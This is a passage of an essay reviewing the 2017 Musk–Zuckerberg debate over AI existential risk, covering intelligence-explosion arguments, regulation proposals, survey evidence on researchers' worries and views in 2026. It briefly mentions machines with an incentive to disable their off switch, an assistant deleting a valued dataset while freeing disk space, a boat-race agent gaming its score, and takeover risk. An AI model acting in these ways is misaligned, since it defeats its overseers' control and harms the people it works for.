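François Chollet went beyond arguing about timing. In his July tweet he had only doubted that AI created new threats, but in November 2017 he published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, an essay against runaway self-improvement, which Brooks had discussed as the Singularity. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, that people with very high IQs do not take over the world, and that self-improving systems such as science meet bottlenecks and advance at a steady pace. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*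 (2017). He replied to the point about environment, "True of chimps; didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps." He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a newer version of AlphaGo that had taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human. Yudkowsky set out only to show that Chollet had not proved an explosion impossible, and he succeeded. But Go is a poor guide to the speed of an intelligence explosion, because a program can play millions of games against itself, while research often has to wait for experiments. Chollet has since conceded some of what he doubted about machines' abilities. Simon Willison's blog quotes him in January 2025 as saying that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1, a test he designed around unfamiliar puzzles, has "non-zero fluid intelligence", though this is little indication of how close it is to a human's.

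### The distraction argument

Etzioni told Discover that Musk's "obsession with AI as an existential threat" distracted from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. Walsh named biased algorithms, killer robots, the loss of privacy and the distortion of political debate online as more urgent problems. Subbarao Kambhampati, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained to Inverse that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting the public debate. He did not mind a small group of people studying superintelligence, though he found the idea far-fetched. He noted that the White House had published a long report on AI and its regulation in 2016 without mentioning Musk's worries about superintelligence.

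Kambhampati was right about Musk's influence on the public debate. Governor Hickenlooper said after Musk spoke that many of the governors felt they were in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison.

Still, the distraction argument doesn't bear on whether Musk's warning was true. The author Martin Ford called Musk's concerns legitimate but thought they drew attention away from unemployment and cybercrime. The argument requires evidence that people who hear about one danger care less about the others. Musk himself was not an example of this, since he signed the letter on autonomous weapons a month after his speech.

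The argument returned after ChatGPT appeared. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how the public assesses risks, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, then tested whether such talk draws attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

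Participants in the main groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

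The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

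One result does fit the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the argument, that a frightening story about the future makes people stop caring about the present. It is weaker evidence against Kambhampati's complaint, because five headlines are very different from years of coverage of a famous man. Participants could also rate both dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of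 long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### The dispute over regulation

Researchers who agreed that Musk was wrong about the danger gave three very different answers to his request for a regulator.

Etzioni told *Discover* that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming." He wanted better public information and research on "AI guardians", programs that would monitor other AI systems and help keep them within the law. Yet on 1 September he proposed rules of his own in a *New York Times* article, which The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reprinted. He wrote that an AI system should obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, disclose that it is not human, and not keep or reveal confidential information without permission from the source.

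This was less of a reversal than it seems, because Etzioni still opposed regulating AI as a field, which he considered too ill-defined and fast-moving. He also warned that China would overtake the United States if Americans slowed down. He wanted to regulate AI's uses, such as driving cars, and in his October lecture he added that AI systems should avoid bias. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had written about AI's long-term risks, saw a problem with the rule on confidential information. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he pointed out that people would get the benefits of AI only if it knew all about them.

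Etzioni meant his first rule to stop companies from using "My A.I. did it" as an excuse. The rule would give the owners of Musk's investing machine a strong reason to be careful. But a court could punish them only after the war had started, which by Musk's argument is too late.

Etzioni also wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable 'off switch'". A law can require such a switch, but engineers still have to work out how to build one that a machine has no incentive to disable, a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had modelled the year before. Etzioni gave a good example of the underlying problem in his lecture, where he imagined telling an assistant to free up space on his hard drive and having it delete a dataset that had taken years to assemble. He attributed this to a lack of common sense, but it is also a small example of Russell's King Midas problem.

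Walsh disagreed with Musk about the danger but agreed that governments should start regulating AI now, by which he meant "the stupid AI we have today". He and Etzioni disagreed about how urgently governments needed to act. Walsh doubted that technology companies could regulate themselves, and said he would be immensely worried for society if some of the giants, such as Google and Facebook, had not been broken up within twenty years.

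Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, wrote that almost everyone he knew considered it "either crazy or hugely premature" to call for regulation because superintelligent AI might soon take over. City AM's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are embroiled in a geeky spat* (2017) quotes him comparing this to calling for the Federal Aviation Administration in 1870, when people knew that heavier-than-air flight was possible in principle but the first controlled flight was still three decades away.

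LeCun's comparison with early aviation is a good argument against detailed safety rules, which nobody could have written for aircraft in 1870. But LeCun had the benefit of hindsight. Two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright thought flight was fifty years away, and he would have considered an aviation agency premature. The United States began to regulate aircraft in 1926 and improved the rules by studying crashes, an approach that Musk had told the governors would not work for AI.

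Nine years after the speech, the US government looks at some AI models before the public can use them. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it does not create a licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models for nearly three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

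Congress had still not passed new AI legislation in late November, and Rubenstein (2026) argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* that the states should step in. Etzioni has become openly skeptical of leaving safety to the companies. In his October 2026 debate with Tegmark, he agreed that corporate self-regulation would not work and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

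## Whether the dispute set researchers against outsiders

The press focused more on Musk and Zuckerberg trading insults than on the researchers' separate reasons. The Jakarta Post's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017), an Agence France-Presse report, described a "rift in the tech community". A BBC summary, which Zerega included in VentureBeat's newsletter, divided people into those who thought AI would do more good than harm and those who thought it could destroy humanity.

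LeCun recast the split between optimists and pessimists as one between mainstream and contrarian views. In a Facebook comment that mocked calls for regulation, he suggested that Zuckerberg belonged to the first group and Musk "and a few others" to the second, City AM reported. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Burch (2017), in *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg’s Artificial Intelligence Divide*, that Musk was "definitely too negative" and that many AI researchers were more positive. Ng prefaced his own doubts with "As an AI insider". If these researchers were right, the public could discount Musk's fears without following the argument behind them.

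### A dinner and a debate

In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, published in The New York Times, Metz (2018) traced the quarrel to a dinner on 19 November 2014. Zuckerberg had invited Musk to his home in Palo Alto, along with two leading researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other executives. They tried and failed to convince Musk that he was wrong. LeCun, who was there, recalled him saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

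In March 2018 Brooks debated Sam Harris, a neuroscientist, philosopher and podcaster, at a private Amazon conference in Palm Springs. Harris argued that the world was in an arms race towards AI, which might not leave researchers enough time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks replied, implying that nobody could ever prove it right or wrong. Etzioni then came up from the audience and spent three minutes telling Harris that AI was too limited to justify so much worry about superintelligence. Metz also quotes him as saying that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not people working on AI. Etzioni said the idea of starting to worry now was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

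Harris fits Etzioni's description. But his claim about a race concerned how companies and governments behave, and building robots doesn't give anyone special knowledge of that. The claim was also less speculative than Brooks implied. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the experts placed competition between developers among the five most severe.

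### The people on each side

Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk was an AI researcher. Both ran companies that employed researchers, and the researchers who sided with Zuckerberg at the dinner worked for him.

Some of the field's founders had also worried about AI. Russell listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the MIT laboratory that Brooks later directed. Turing had considered keeping machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but did not put much faith in the idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, fitted neither camp. He told Metz that both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme. He said the danger had not arrived, but researchers should prepare for it while things were quiet.

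Etzioni had already made his claim about researchers in a 2016 article, whose subtitle said that few of "the people who should really know" considered AI a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked researchers whether AI was a threat. His survey had one question, about when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent of respondents chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that these respondents saw no threat, but Russell, who was worried about AI, had given the same answer.

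Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger of AI. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That figure overstates their fear of extinction, since "on balance bad" covers much milder outcomes. But Bostrom's survey addressed the right question, and Etzioni had no evidence on it. In his response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not address his own survey's failure to ask about danger.

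Zuckerberg had divided the two sides differently, by saying that anyone who argued against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell asked in 2019 whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He added that nobody would build AI if it had no benefits, and that a disaster would keep anyone from enjoying those benefits. His example was nuclear power. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity a year as it had just before the Chernobyl accident.

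Russell was right that a warning is not an attack on the technology, but he did not address the rest of Zuckerberg's complaint, about people "arguing for slowing down the process of building AI". Musk had described a pause to the governors, and delaying safer cars means more people die. The nuclear example also partly supports Zuckerberg, because public fear contributed to that slump along with the accidents.

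### What researchers said when asked

By the time Etzioni spoke of a fringe in 2018, much better evidence had appeared. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported researchers' views on danger from the same survey that produced two conflicting forecasts of when machines could do all human work. In May and June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 conference authors contacted (21 percent) responded. They gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects on humanity of machines that outperform people at every task. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent.

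A median is the middle answer. If five researchers say 0, 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent, the median is 5 and the average is 15.2. If the last two had said 6 and 7 instead, the median would still be 5, but the average would be 3.8. So the result means that at least half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more, not that they agreed on 5 percent or that one researcher in twenty expected extinction. The question also asked about the effects of such machines once they exist, so someone who saw an even chance of anyone ever building them, and a 5 percent chance of disaster if so, would put the overall risk at 2.5 percent.

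Some respondents to the same survey also assessed Russell's argument about getting what you ask for and not what you want. Seventy percent of them thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 percent thought the problem less valuable to work on now than others in the field. LeCun and Etzioni had therefore judged their colleagues' priorities fairly well, but they were wrong if they meant that hardly anyone in the field took the danger seriously.

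*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey that repeated the questions. The 2,778 researchers who answered came from six conferences and journals and were about 15 percent of those contacted.

| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% |
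| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 54% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 70% |

In 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Asked directly about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", between 41 and 51 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording. Yet 55 percent also attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently share Brooks's low opinion of the public debate but not his confidence that the danger is remote.

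#### Objections to the surveys

Several researchers distrusted these figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, had taken money from funders who worry about existential risk. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that junior people were more likely to reply.

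Mitchell's suspicion was right about the 2016 survey, whose respondents had worked in the field for an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. But in 2023 seniority made little difference to the answers about bad outcomes. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answered the charge that worried people had inflated the result by pointing out that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of such machines also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment.

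That is a good answer about who replied, but Dietterich's other objection, that most respondents were not doing careful risk analysis, still holds. In the first version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) noted that college graduates in a related study gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Although the surveys are a poor guide to the size of the risk, they are good evidence against the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

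#### Newer surveys

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked a very different question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026): what one thing most worried researchers about AI? In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analyzed 4,260 replies, about 4 percent. Only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each named about three times as often.

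O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to talk of extinction, and it does show that extinction is not what most researchers think of first. But it is compatible with the earlier results, because a researcher who expects AI to cause mass unemployment and gives extinction a 5 percent chance would probably name unemployment.

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted in late 2025 gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Their definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. Recent estimates of the risk of extinction are scarce. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared chatbots' estimates with those of AI researchers that November, but the researchers' estimates dated from 2023, before most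 of the recent advances.

### Familiarity with the argument

Brooks believed that people feared AI because they did not know the technology. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the opposite possibility, that experts dismiss the danger because they do not know the argument for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part.

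Of these, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to Bostrom's thesis that machines with very different goals would all have reason to keep running. Experts who knew less about safety research were more likely to see AI as a tool that people can control. Only 15 percent of those familiar with "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41 percent of the rest.

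Participants who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation. Causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program in which Field did the study. He also had participants read a short passage, in some cases from Russell's 2014 essay, and their opinions barely changed. They read for only five minutes, but the result is evidence against the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they just heard the argument.

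The safety researchers in Field's study knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning methods. Each group had a gap in its knowledge, but Brooks had noticed only one of these gaps.

### What building AI teaches about its dangers

People who build AI know what current systems can do and how they fail, so Brooks and Etzioni were good judges of how little AlphaGo's victories proved. But that knowledge did not make researchers good at predicting the next advance. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, LeCun said that such a program was unlikely to exist, according to Metz.

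Good forecasters are not necessarily more worried than builders, though. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues summarize, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. This gives some support to Brooks's doubts, but it goes against the expertise argument, because the outsiders were less worried than the experts.

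Other parts of the question lie mostly outside AI engineering. Whether a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off is partly a question of decision theory, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved an answer for a simple case. Whether companies would hold back a profitable but dangerous system is a question of economics and politics. In 2017 no one had built a machine like the ones Bostrom described, so no one had experience of controlling one. The nearest cases were toy examples, such as an OpenAI program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead spun in circles, ramming other boats, because that scored more points. Builders' experience is much better evidence in 2026 than it was then, because their systems more closely resemble the ones in the argument.

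Even where builders have relevant knowledge, their majority opinion may be skewed. Singh explained why when he said that researchers were positive about AI, "otherwise we wouldn't be working in this area". Suppose 100 equally able students consider a career in AI, 30 think AI could end in disaster, and 20 of those 30 choose other work. A survey of the remaining 80 would find 10 worried people, or 12.5 percent instead of 30 percent, although nobody had changed their mind or learned anything.

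The reverse happens among people who study AI's dangers, since they usually chose the subject because they were already afraid. At a public event on the topic at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Money can also bias both groups, because an AI company loses sales if governments restrict its products and a safety institute loses donors if the danger turns out to be small.

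The expertise argument gives a reason to check what Musk said about current AI against what the people who build it know. It gives almost no reason to dismiss the longer-term argument, especially when AI researchers make it too. Their warnings are most persuasive when they give something up to make them, such as a well-paid job.

### The line-up in December 2026

The picture of researchers against outsiders was hard to maintain after hundreds of people signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, but LeCun did not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023. *The Economics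 of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01 percent.

Some researchers have become more alarmed since. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Forbes Australia reported, Christiano, whose training method the chatbot companies adopted, said he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton said there that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

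Many people who worry about AI now work for the companies building the most advanced systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance that something will go catastrophically wrong for civilization. According to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In October, Bengio published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

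Other researchers share LeCun's doubts. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This view concerns how to reach AGI, and someone who holds it may still think AGI would be dangerous. But the survey shows that the timing argument still has many supporters among researchers.

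Musk and Zuckerberg are now competitors in AI. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. The research group Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center in the world in September 2026. Musk has put the chance of AI going badly wrong at 10 to 20 percent. In 2025 Zuckerberg set up a superintelligence laboratory at Meta, Facebook's parent company. That July he wrote in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was in sight and would raise new safety concerns.
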